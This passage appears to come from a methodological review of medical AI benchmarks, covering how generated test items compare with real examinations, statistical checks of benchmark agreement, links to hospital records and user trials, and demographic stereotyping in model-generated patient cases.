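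Discrimination usually compares each item with the total score, so when generated items make up half the test, they are partly compared with each other. If the longest option is correct in every generated item, test-takers who always pick it will do well on those items and get higher totals, so the items may appear to discriminate well. Comparing each generated item with the score on the real items alone avoids this problem.

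Mixing generated and real questions matters less for models, which can answer each question in a separate session. Using the same prompt, settings and grader for both kinds matters more, because changing only the prompt greatly changed one model's score on the Polish examinations.

Because recruiting students is expensive, researchers are looking for substitutes. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that attempts to predict difficulty from an item's text have had limited success, and items on similar topics can differ greatly in difficulty. It instead has models rate or answer items from the USMLE and the US certifying examination for physician assistants. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 study items of known difficulty and write a guide to what makes them hard, which other models then used to judge new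 items. Models' answers could replace students' only if the same items tended to be hard for models and people.

### Item response models

An item's difficulty index depends on who takes the test. The same item might have an index of 0.60 in a first-year class and 0.90 in a final-year class. Item response theory deals with this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each item's characteristics together. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

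P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale where the reference group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which someone has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A higher b therefore means a harder item, whereas a higher difficulty index means an easier one. The item's discrimination is a. If the thyroid item had b = 0 and a = 1, a student one standard deviation above average would have a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a student one standard deviation below average would have a 27% chance. With a = 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%.

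This version does not account for guessing, so the predicted chance of a correct answer approaches zero as ability falls. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance for each item.

If generated and real items measure the same ability, one value of θ for each test-taker should predict the answers to both. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to compare pairs of benchmarks on 53 models. They first gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, then a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

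Modeling a separate ability for each benchmark, instead of one shared ability, improved the AUC by 0.062 when one benchmark rewarded refusing harmful requests and the other rewarded answering harmless ones. The improvement was only 0.011 when one benchmark tested knowledge and the other tested reasoning. If a single ability can account for performance on both knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, it could easily do the same for MedQA and a generated medical benchmark, even if the two test different medical content.

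The next check is for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) tested for it in a generated examination by predicting each answer from the student's estimated ability and group. It flagged two items, one with a shift of 76.61 in the log-odds, which, taken literally, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 10³³. Estimates this large usually appear when nearly everyone in one group gives the same answer, so they are a sign of too little data.

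That study compared stronger students with weaker ones. For a synthetic benchmark, comparing students with models would be more useful. Suppose a group of students and a group of models do equally well on human-written items but not on generated ones:

| | Human-written items | Generated items |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 80% | 85% |
| Models | 80% | 95% |

The generated items are easier for both groups, but much more so for the models. They might contain wording that models recognize and students don't, or they might require more factual recall, which models are very good at. The comparison would show which items to examine, but a person would still have to work out why the results on them differ.

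### Models and students find different items hard

Health professionals in Spain compete for specialty training places in national examinations. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) tested models on the 839 valid items from the January 2026 examinations in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts. The best of these 12 configurations scored 94.8%.

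For 828 of the items, García-Hidalgo compared the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of model configurations that did. The correlation was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). It couldn't have been close to 1 because all 12 configurations answered 668 of the items correctly, regardless of how difficult those items were for people. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated models that resembled better-prepared candidates and had difficulty with the same items as people did. The simulated correlation was 0.63, so the models' high scores alone don't explain why the real one was only 0.40.

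Images are one likely reason, since even when the models received the image, their odds of answering image items correctly were about a third of their odds on other items. Once García-Hidalgo allowed for how plausible each option was, the models also showed no particular tendency to pick the wrong answer that candidates chose most often.

Always choosing the longest option would have scored 34.6% on these examinations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Option length was therefore a clue here too, but García-Hidalgo found no clear link between such surface features and the models' accuracy.

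The 0.40 correlation is a reason for caution when setting the difficulty of a model test from student data. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used 2,815 items from a Chinese national examination, with difficulty and discrimination values estimated from more than 40,000 medical students. A program chose each item to suit the model's estimated ability and stopped once the estimate was precise enough, after 37 items on average. Across 38 models, the results correlated at 0.988 with those from the full item bank.

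This shows that a short test can stand in for a long one, but not that the students' values suit models. Both estimates used the same values, so any errors in those values would affect both. The models also scored from 32% to 91% on the full bank, and almost any selection of items will separate models that far apart. Even randomly chosen items gave a high correlation. On the full bank, the estimated abilities put the models in the same order as their percentage scores, so the students' data did not change the ranking.

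Zheng and colleagues also report that the short test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank. This match is surprisingly close. The program stopped at a standard error of 0.3, nearly four times the average gap between neighboring models, so a few models should have changed places by chance.

A developer who wants to rank models should estimate difficulty from models' answers, though student data are still useful for finding wrong keys and confusing stems. Students may find an item hard because few of them remember a rare enzyme, even though almost every model answers it correctly. An adaptive test that relied on the students' results would give that item to the strongest models, and their answers would do almost nothing to distinguish them.

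### Agreement across many models

Benchmark agreement testing compares how two benchmarks rank the same models, without looking at individual items. Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the ranks, or Kendall's τ (tau), which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs. If two benchmarks disagree about five of them, τ is (40 − 5) / 45, or 0.78.

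Perlitz and colleagues formalized the method in 2024. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that they showed the result depends on which models researchers include, how many they include, and whether they compare the whole ranking or only the top. A generated benchmark might rank a leading model far above a small one, as any examination would, and still be useless for choosing between two leading models.

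*Medmarks* contains most of what is needed to compare generated medical benchmarks with real examinations. Warner and colleagues ran the same 71 model configurations on examination sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and on several synthetic sets, including PubHealthBench and MedConceptsQA. A program builds the MedConceptsQA items by pairing medical codes with descriptions. The analysis compares the models rather than the benchmarks. The average scores show that PubHealthBench is easier than MedQA, but not whether the two rank models alike. A heat map gives the individual scores, so someone else could calculate how closely the benchmarks agree.

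Low agreement with MedQA wouldn't necessarily indicate a flaw in PubHealthBench, because PubHealthBench covers public health guidance while MedQA questions mostly describe patients. The examination sets also have faults. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* found MedQA items that depend on a photograph, a heart tracing or a study summary that the dataset doesn't include. One MedMCQA item listed only the letters A to D as its four options.

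Another way to test agreement is to choose models using the generated questions and check whether the choices were good. *Routing with Generated Data* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with MedMCQA and three general benchmarks. One selection method picked the three best models for each type of question and took a majority vote. With a pool of six small models, it averaged 50.2% when it learned from real questions. It averaged 40.7% when it learned from questions and answer keys written by Exaone 3.5 7.8B, also a small model. Three models picked at random scored 41.6%, so selecting with the generated questions was slightly worse than selecting at random.

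Exaone's answer keys were probably the main problem. A method that ignored them and relied on agreement among the models did only about one point worse on generated questions than on real ones. On questions in the style of MedMCQA, Exaone's keys matched the answers of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, 75.4% of the time.

### Few models, high scores and unreliable tests

Three statistical problems can make agreement look better or worse than it is. One is having too few models. Suppose a developer finds a correlation of 0.80 between a generated benchmark and an examination. The 95% confidence interval depends heavily on the number of models:

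| Number of models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 |
| 15 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

As with the Glianorex correlation, even these intervals are too narrow because some of the models are related. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, allowed for this by resampling whole families. They also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older benchmark project, but had only three models in common. Even perfect agreement would be weak evidence, because a random ranking of three models would produce it one time in six.

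High scores (saturation) also make models hard to rank. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 95%, another's is 94%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test of 839 items, the weaker model will finish ahead about 18% of the time. Two such tests would rank the models differently about 30% of the time, even if they measured the same thing. Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one.

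A harder item bank would help, but items that are hard for students may still be too easy for some models. In the bank that Zheng and colleagues used, the hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an estimated ability of 2.25. If that item had average discrimination, o1 would have about a 70% chance of answering it correctly under the item response formula.

Chance also lowers correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. If two tests are imperfectly reliable, the correlation between their scores will be lower than the correlation between the abilities they measure:

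observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation is 0.90 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.90 × √0.48, or about 0.62. A developer might reject a good benchmark because of the lower figure.

*Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* reports a test of 42 students on 25 physiology items written by people and 25 written by AI. The reliabilities were 0.67 and 0.57, respectively. At these reliabilities, even if the two sets measured exactly the same knowledge, the expected correlation between their scores would be only about 0.62. By the Spearman–Brown formula, increasing the AI set to 100 similar items would raise its reliability to about 0.84.

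Even a large benchmark can be unreliable if the models have similar scores. If a varied group of models averages 80% on a 1,000-item benchmark, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the benchmark's reliability is roughly 0.98. For leading models that average 93%, with a standard deviation of one point, its reliability is only about 0.6. Including weak models therefore tends to raise the benchmark's correlation with examination scores, even though the items are the same.

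The order of the answer options can also add noise to scores. Warner and colleagues found that Grok 4's score on M-ARC, a set of 100 medical items, varied by 11 points when they shuffled the options. It varied by only two points when they repeated the test with the options in the same order, so rerunning a benchmark without shuffling can make it look more reliable than it is.

### Why agreement with an examination isn't enough

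A generated benchmark could avoid all these problems, correlate closely with a real examination and still not measure medical knowledge. Scores on the questions about the invented Glianorex correlated with MedQA scores at about 0.77. The correlation was no higher for real examinations: for models from 2024 and earlier, Kweon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.763 between MedQA and the Korean licensing examinations for health professionals. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models and different kinds of correlation.

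MedQA correlated more strongly with benchmarks that have little or nothing to do with medicine. The correlation was 0.928 with MMLU-Pro, 0.909 with BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), and 0.840 with IFEval (a test of whether models follow instructions such as a word limit).

Kweon and colleagues conclude that MedQA can't replace a Korean examination because language and medical practice differ too much. Noise may also have lowered the Korean correlation. For example, Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.4% on the pharmacists' examination but 27.3% on the nurses', the one of the four on which most models scored highest. The low score looks more like a formatting failure than ignorance of nursing.

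Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the two sets of medical examinations have in common beyond general ability. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures agree among models with the same score on a third:

partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²))

The Korean examinations correlated with BBH at 0.728. Holding BBH constant reduces their correlation with MedQA from 0.763 to:

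(0.763 − 0.728 × 0.909) / √((1 − 0.728²) × (1 − 0.909²)) ≈ 0.35

Most of the agreement therefore seems to come from whatever makes a model good at reasoning tasks. The remaining 0.35 could include medical knowledge, but also anything else the examinations share, such as the multiple-choice format. The calculation may also remove some of the effect of medical knowledge, since models that reason better usually know more medicine.

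Outside medicine, too, benchmarks that test different abilities can rank models similarly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on knowledge benchmarks often agreed as closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks as with those on other knowledge benchmarks. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), IFEval, a test of instruction following, had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks.

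High correlations can't support all the conclusions researchers draw from them. Zheng and colleagues found that their multiple-choice results correlated at 0.83 with scores on open-ended medical questions, and took this as evidence that the models weren't relying on multiple-choice tricks. But differences in general ability between models could produce the same correlation, even if tricks also raised the multiple-choice scores. Yuan and colleagues' average correlation of 0.833 between generated and human-written tests is ambiguous for the same reason.

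Discriminant validity is a more demanding test, which requires a medical benchmark to agree better with medical examinations than with general ones. Desai and colleagues applied this kind of test to BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and found that its accuracy scores tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. They have published the answers of all 53 models, so a developer could make the comparison by running only the new benchmark on some of the same models. But MedQA might fail this test, given how closely it tracks MMLU-Pro and BBH.

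An experiment that changes what a model knows would be more convincing than any correlation. A developer could train one copy of a model on endocrinology texts and another on an equal amount of cardiology text, with no test questions in either. If the benchmark measures medical knowledge, the first copy should score higher on the endocrinology items and the second on the cardiology items. General ability and skill at multiple-choice tests can't easily explain that pattern, because both copies started with the same amount of each. Existing medical models are less suitable for this experiment, because their extra training can combine medical facts with practice on examination questions.

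## Checking benchmarks against clinical records and real users

Close agreement between a generated benchmark and an examination does not show that either test predicts how a model will do with patients. Researchers have studied this by comparing benchmark scores with models' answers about hospital patients, and by giving models to members of the public. The main studies tested MedQA, not generated benchmarks, but they still matter for generated benchmarks because validating one against MedQA cannot show whether it measures anything MedQA leaves out.

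### MedQA items matched to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues classified the correct answer to each MedQA item as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard medical catalog. They then searched the records of a large academic medical center for ten progress notes in which a physician had listed that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For the thyroid item, for example, they would look for ten notes that mention Hashimoto thyroiditis. The models had to reach the physician's decision from the rest of the record, without answer options.

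The main measure was α, the chance that a model is right about a matched hospital case, given that it answered the MedQA item correctly. All seven models are now old. The first three columns of figures come from Alaa and colleagues, and the last is derived from them.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | α: hospital cases after a correct MedQA answer | Hospital cases after a wrong MedQA answer (implied) |
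|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues argue that α would approach 1 if MedQA had perfect criterion validity. But α was only slightly higher than each model's overall accuracy on the hospital cases, so they conclude that a correct MedQA answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

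But a low α mostly shows that the hospital task was hard, because α can't approach 1 unless the model does about as well in the hospital as on the examination. GPT-4 was right about 28% of the hospital cases and 71% of the MedQA items. Even if every hospital case it got right had matched an item it got right, α would have been only 0.28 / 0.71, or 0.39. For PMY MedLlama, the maximum possible α was 0.48, and the actual α was 0.45.

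A fairer comparison is between hospital cases matched to items the model got right and those matched to items it got wrong. If m is the MedQA score and every item counts equally, the second figure is:

accuracy after a wrong answer = (overall hospital accuracy − m × α) / (1 − m)

For GPT-4 this gives (0.28 − 0.71 × 0.29) / 0.29, or about 0.26, so a correct MedQA answer was almost no help in predicting whether the model would get the matched cases right. For PMY MedLlama the difference was large, at 45% versus 9%. MedQA answers can therefore be quite useful for predicting which hospital cases a given model will get right. This need not reflect clinical skill, since a model that readily names common diseases will do well on those diseases in both settings.

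MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. The rank correlation between the first two columns is about −0.04, so models with higher MedQA scores were no more likely to do well on the hospital cases. Alaa and colleagues call the relationship "a modest correlation" but later note that the rankings don't match. They also write that GPT-4 came first on MedQA, but in their table PMY MedLlama ranks higher.

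GPT-4 complicates the comparison because it often gave no answer when shown hospital notes. If those cases counted as wrong, its 28% reflects both missing and wrong answers. Leaving it out raises the correlation only from −0.04 to 0.12. But the full comparison has only seven models, so the 95% confidence interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.77 to 0.74. The data therefore rule out very close agreement but little else.

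Matching by answer code is also crude, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. A note may list Hashimoto thyroiditis because the doctor has just diagnosed it, or because a patient with a broken hip has taken thyroid tablets for twenty years. The second note doesn't show whether a model can recognize the disease. The method also doesn't work for answers that name a mechanism or a test.

The seven models averaged 61% on MedQA and 36% on the hospital cases. Alaa and colleagues suggest that the missing answer options are a likely reason for the drop. They could explain all of it, since Nananukul and Kejriwal's models, though different, lost about 31 points when they answered MedQA itself without the options. The 25-point drop therefore isn't evidence that hospital notes are harder than examination vignettes.

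The content of MedQA questions and hospital notes provides better evidence that the two differ. Alaa and colleagues used software to extract medical concepts from both and found far more in the notes, many of them irrelevant to the decision. They also sorted the material into 15 kinds of clinical situation and found that MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

### A second study found a correlation of 0.59

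Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, reached a more favorable result by pooling 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 studies, each of which compared at least three models on a clinical task. They checked whether the models that did better on a benchmark also did better on those tasks. The average rank correlation for MedQA was 0.59, the highest of any benchmark they examined.

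Much of this "clinical performance" was measured with other tests. Two-thirds of the evaluations used multiple-choice questions. Clinical vignettes supplied 39% of them, quizzes 23% and board examinations 16%. MedQA scores correlated at 0.76 with results on board examination questions and at 0.54 with results on vignettes. The correlation was 0.70 for diagnosis but only 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text.

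The two studies are largely compatible. Working from hospital notes requires a model to find the relevant facts in a cluttered document, and MedQA scores predicted performance on that kind of task worst in Kim and Yoon's data. Alaa and colleagues' confidence interval also includes 0.59, so the results don't strictly conflict.

The results also depend on which models are tested. GPT models accounted for just over half of Kim and Yoon's evaluations, and GPT-4 was consistently among the best. But it came second to last on Alaa and colleagues' hospital cases, perhaps because it sometimes refused to answer. Alaa and colleagues also tested models with extra medical training, which may raise examination scores more than clinical ability. Kim and Yoon found that such models did no better on clinical tasks than general models of similar size.

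MedQA's correlation of 0.59 with clinical performance is also weak evidence that it measures medical knowledge in particular. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correlated with clinical performance at 0.54, and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.52. As with the Korean examinations, much of the agreement probably comes from general ability.

Kim and Yoon's results also call for caution because about 42% of the medical benchmark scores were unpublished and had to be estimated statistically. The average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so the result for any single task is very noisy. The overall average is steadier, but the figures for small groups of tasks, such as the 0.28 for information extraction (13 tasks), are not.

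### A trial with members of the public

In both of those studies, researchers chose what information the model saw, but patients who use a chatbot have to decide for themselves what to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. They worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, and had to name a condition that might explain them and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any other source they liked.

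When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, while the control group did so 47% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

The differences were smaller for choosing what to do. The models alone were right in only 56.3% of cases, and people using them in less than 44.2%, which did not clearly differ from the control group. The trial therefore supports Bean and colleagues' conclusion that people are better off without a chatbot only for naming the condition. The models' own score shows that users weren't the only problem, and a benchmark that asked only for the diagnosis would have missed this weakness.

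Users and models both failed to communicate clearly. One participant described severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (The Star, 2026) attributes about half of the mistakes to what users typed. This share is probably rough, since the researchers inspected only 30 of the conversations by hand, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Models also reacted strongly to small changes in wording, such as whether a headache had started "suddenly". When they gave good advice, they often mixed it with bad. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and users adopted 1.33 of them. Only about a third of the adopted conditions were correct.

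Bean and colleagues then checked two kinds of test that didn't involve real users, and neither predicted where real conversations would go wrong. The models had done well on multiple-choice medical questions. When language models played the patients, they did better than the real participants.

The result for simulated patients is the more worrying one for synthetic benchmarks, because it suggests that replacing multiple-choice items with conversations does not necessarily solve the problem. Benchmarks such as *MTDiag* and *PatientAgentBench* simulate patients, but a language model that plays a patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and describes things well. It may mention the location of the pain without being asked, which the person with suspected indigestion failed to do.

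The trial tested only three models, so it can't show how well benchmarks rank models for use by the public. Its participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it better or worse. The Decoder points out that the researchers tested no reasoning models and left out the instructions that companies add to their chatbots. A newer chatbot that asks follow-up questions might recover some of the missing details.

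One such system has taken medical histories from 98 real patients at a single hospital. Supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With no stops in 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. The study, funded by Google's parent company, had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether patients were better off.

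### Which patients and problems are missing

Test cases that doctors write usually contain everything needed to solve them, as do cases that language models write from guidelines. Real requests for help are often less complete and involve different problems. Rajkomar and colleagues compared the questions in six consumer benchmarks with a national survey of visits to US doctors' offices. Managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of the questions but the main reason for 39% of visits. Preventive care accounted for 2.7% of questions and 23% of visits. Only 0.6% of the questions contained text copied from a medical record, such as a discharge summary.

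Office visits are an imperfect standard, since people may ask a chatbot about things they wouldn't take to a doctor. Fewer than 11% of the questions mentioned a child or an older adult, but this may undercount the questions that apply to them, since a question such as "What are the side effects of ibuprofen?" doesn't mention anyone's age. Several of the six benchmarks consist of questions that real people typed into search engines or forums, so generation alone can't explain the gaps, although a generator could help fill them.

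### Stereotyped patients

When a language model generates a patient case, it often generates the patient's age, sex and ethnicity too. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for 1,000 cases of each of 18 conditions. Of the 1,000 patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference.

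In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the earlier GPT-4 experiment with two reasoning models from early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They generated 36,000 cases and compared them with US statistics. With o3-mini, the share of patients from at least one racial group was off by more than 20 percentage points in 14 of the 18 conditions, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12 for GPT-4. The newer models don't seem to have improved, though Docking and colleagues used the published GPT-4 figures rather than rerunning that model.

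A likely cause is that a model writes one case at a time and makes each patient typical. If 60% of people with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most typical patient will describe only women. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation, since it referred to groups in which a disease was "more prevalent" without using any actual rates. But typicality can't explain everything, because in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, 88% of the patients with high blood pressure that GPT-4 invented were men, compared with about 49% of real patients.

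Such stereotypes leave gaps in a benchmark's coverage and also provide clues to its answers. Suppose that half of real sarcoidosis patients are Black, compared with a fifth of patients with the other diseases in a test. Learning that a patient is Black should then multiply the odds of sarcoidosis by 0.50 / 0.20, or 2.5. If the generator makes 97% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, the multiplier on the benchmark rises to 0.97 / 0.20, or about 4.9. For a patient who isn't Black, the multiplier falls from 0.63 to about 0.04. A model that had learned the same stereotype would score higher on this benchmark but would be more likely to miss sarcoidosis in a white patient.

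A reviewer who reads one item at a time would miss this demographic skew, and prompting the model to correct it may not help. Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease was in different groups, but little changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. A safer method is to have a program draw each patient's age, sex and ethnicity from published statistics, much as DDXPlus does with age and sex, and let the language model write only the prose.

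### Synthetic records

Generating a whole medical record gives a model more room for error than generating a vignette. In *Almost Clinical*, Sharoff, Baker and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, write mental health records for 12,960 invented British patients. Each model wrote four kinds of document per patient. One of the researchers, a professor of mental health nursing, then read a sample of 192.

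The documents had the right structure and mostly the right vocabulary, but many details were wrong. Referral letters between specialists explained what an SSRI is, although every psychiatrist knows that it is a type of antidepressant. Doses tended to be at or above the top of the recommended range. Some passages were oddly vague, with patients receiving unspecified "antipsychotics" and "laboratory tests". Llama also sometimes confused two sections of the Mental Health Act that allow doctors to detain a patient.

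Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes about doses and the law. The textbook style may be harder to remove, because real psychiatric records are confidential and models have presumably seen few of them. Textbook-style records explain their own terms, which makes them easier to understand than real ones, so a model could do well on questions about them and still struggle with a hospital's abbreviations.

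Sharoff and colleagues also measured stereotyping directly by varying only the patients' ethnicity. Marijuana appeared 25 times in Llama's records for white British patients and 1,189 times in those for Afro-Caribbean patients. There were twice as many Afro-Caribbean patients, so their rate per patient was about 24 times as high. In Mistral's records, it was about 1.5 times as high.

### What users ask about

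A generator that works through a set of documents tends to spread its questions evenly over them. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, a study outside medicine, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) found that real users' questions were less evenly spread. They were building a chatbot to answer students' questions at a Warsaw university. A Google tool generated 1,851 test questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and a survey collected 322 questions that students had recently needed answered.

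| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share about the three most popular documents | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Not answerable from one fixed document | 0% | 49% |
| Correct document among the top five search results | 82% to 90% | 53% to 55% |

A typical student question was "Timetable?". The generated questions drew on 165 documents and the students' questions on 53, partly because there were far more generated questions. The share of questions about the three most popular documents is a better comparison.

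The two sets of questions also supported different choices of search method. The method that did best on the generated questions had no advantage on the students' questions and took eight times as long as the fastest method. But a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular documents would have matched the best result on the students' questions. Real questions can be a poor test of some abilities because a few popular topics dominate them.

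PubHealthBench spreads its questions evenly by design, since its generator wrote two items for each piece of guidance. A rule that thousands of parents look up every winter has the same weight as one that hardly anyone needs. This can change which model looks better. Suppose that 5% of topics attract half of all questions from users. Model A gets 98% right on those topics and 80% on the rest, while model B gets 80% and 90%:

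| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every topic counts equally | 80.9% | 89.5% |
| Topics weighted by use | 89.0% | 85.0% |

A developer who knows what people ask can reweight the existing scores without writing new questions. The weights shouldn't depend only on how often people ask a question, because a rare one about a dangerous drug interaction may matter more than a thousand about colds.

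Real users also ask shorter and vaguer questions than the generated ones, a difference that reweighting can't fix. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared questions that GPT-4o wrote for four document collections with human-written questions, including two sets drawn from employees' real queries. The generated questions were generally more specific than those queries. Scores on the generated questions put search settings in much the same order as scores on the human-written ones, but they did not reliably rank language models. Each comparison involved only four or five systems, all now old.

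That result is awkward for medical benchmarks, whose main purpose is to compare models. *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a 2026 position paper, argues that benchmarks should be used only to find promising models, not to justify using them on patients. Even for this more limited use, a benchmark has to identify the right models.

### What generated items can do better than records

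Clinical records are also a flawed source of test items because they contain few cases of rare diseases. A hospital with 300,000 patients would have about three cases of a disease that affects one person in 100,000, but Alaa and colleagues' method needs ten notes for every answer. A generator can produce as many cases as a developer wants. The consumer benchmarks that Rajkomar and colleagues examined included only 39 questions about malaria and 25 about tuberculosis, a shortage that generated items could easily correct. The developer would still need a specialist to check them, since a model may be unreliable on a disease that appears rarely in its training data.

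The doctor's decision in a record may also have been wrong. Zack and colleagues cite an experiment in which cardiologists were more likely to rate angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, as highly useful for a male patient than for a female patient with the same symptoms. If doctors make real decisions in the same way, a benchmark that takes its answer key from charts will reward models for copying those decisions. Writers of generated questions can base the key on the evidence instead.

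Generated items are most useful for changing one detail at a time. In hospital records, men and women with chest pain also differ in other ways, such as age and other illnesses, which makes it hard to tell which difference a model responded to. Zack and colleagues changed only the patient's race or gender in 19 written teaching cases. In seven of them, this significantly changed how high GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis. In the case of a teenager with a sore throat, GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient but for only 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. When it didn't rank glandular fever first, it tended to suggest gonorrhea.

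The developer has to decide in advance whether a change should affect the answer. The patient's race shouldn't matter much in the sore throat item, but reversing the hormone levels in the thyroid item should change the correct answer from Hashimoto thyroiditis to Graves disease. A model that responds only to the fatigue and weight gain will choose Hashimoto thyroiditis both times. If a model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly, blind guessing among four options succeeds one time in 16 instead of one in four.

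The same method could reproduce the failures in the Oxford trial. A developer could take the gallstones scenario, remove the pain's location, then its severity, then its frequency, and check whether the model asks for each missing detail. A generator can make thousands of such cases, but only conversations with real patients can show which details people leave out.
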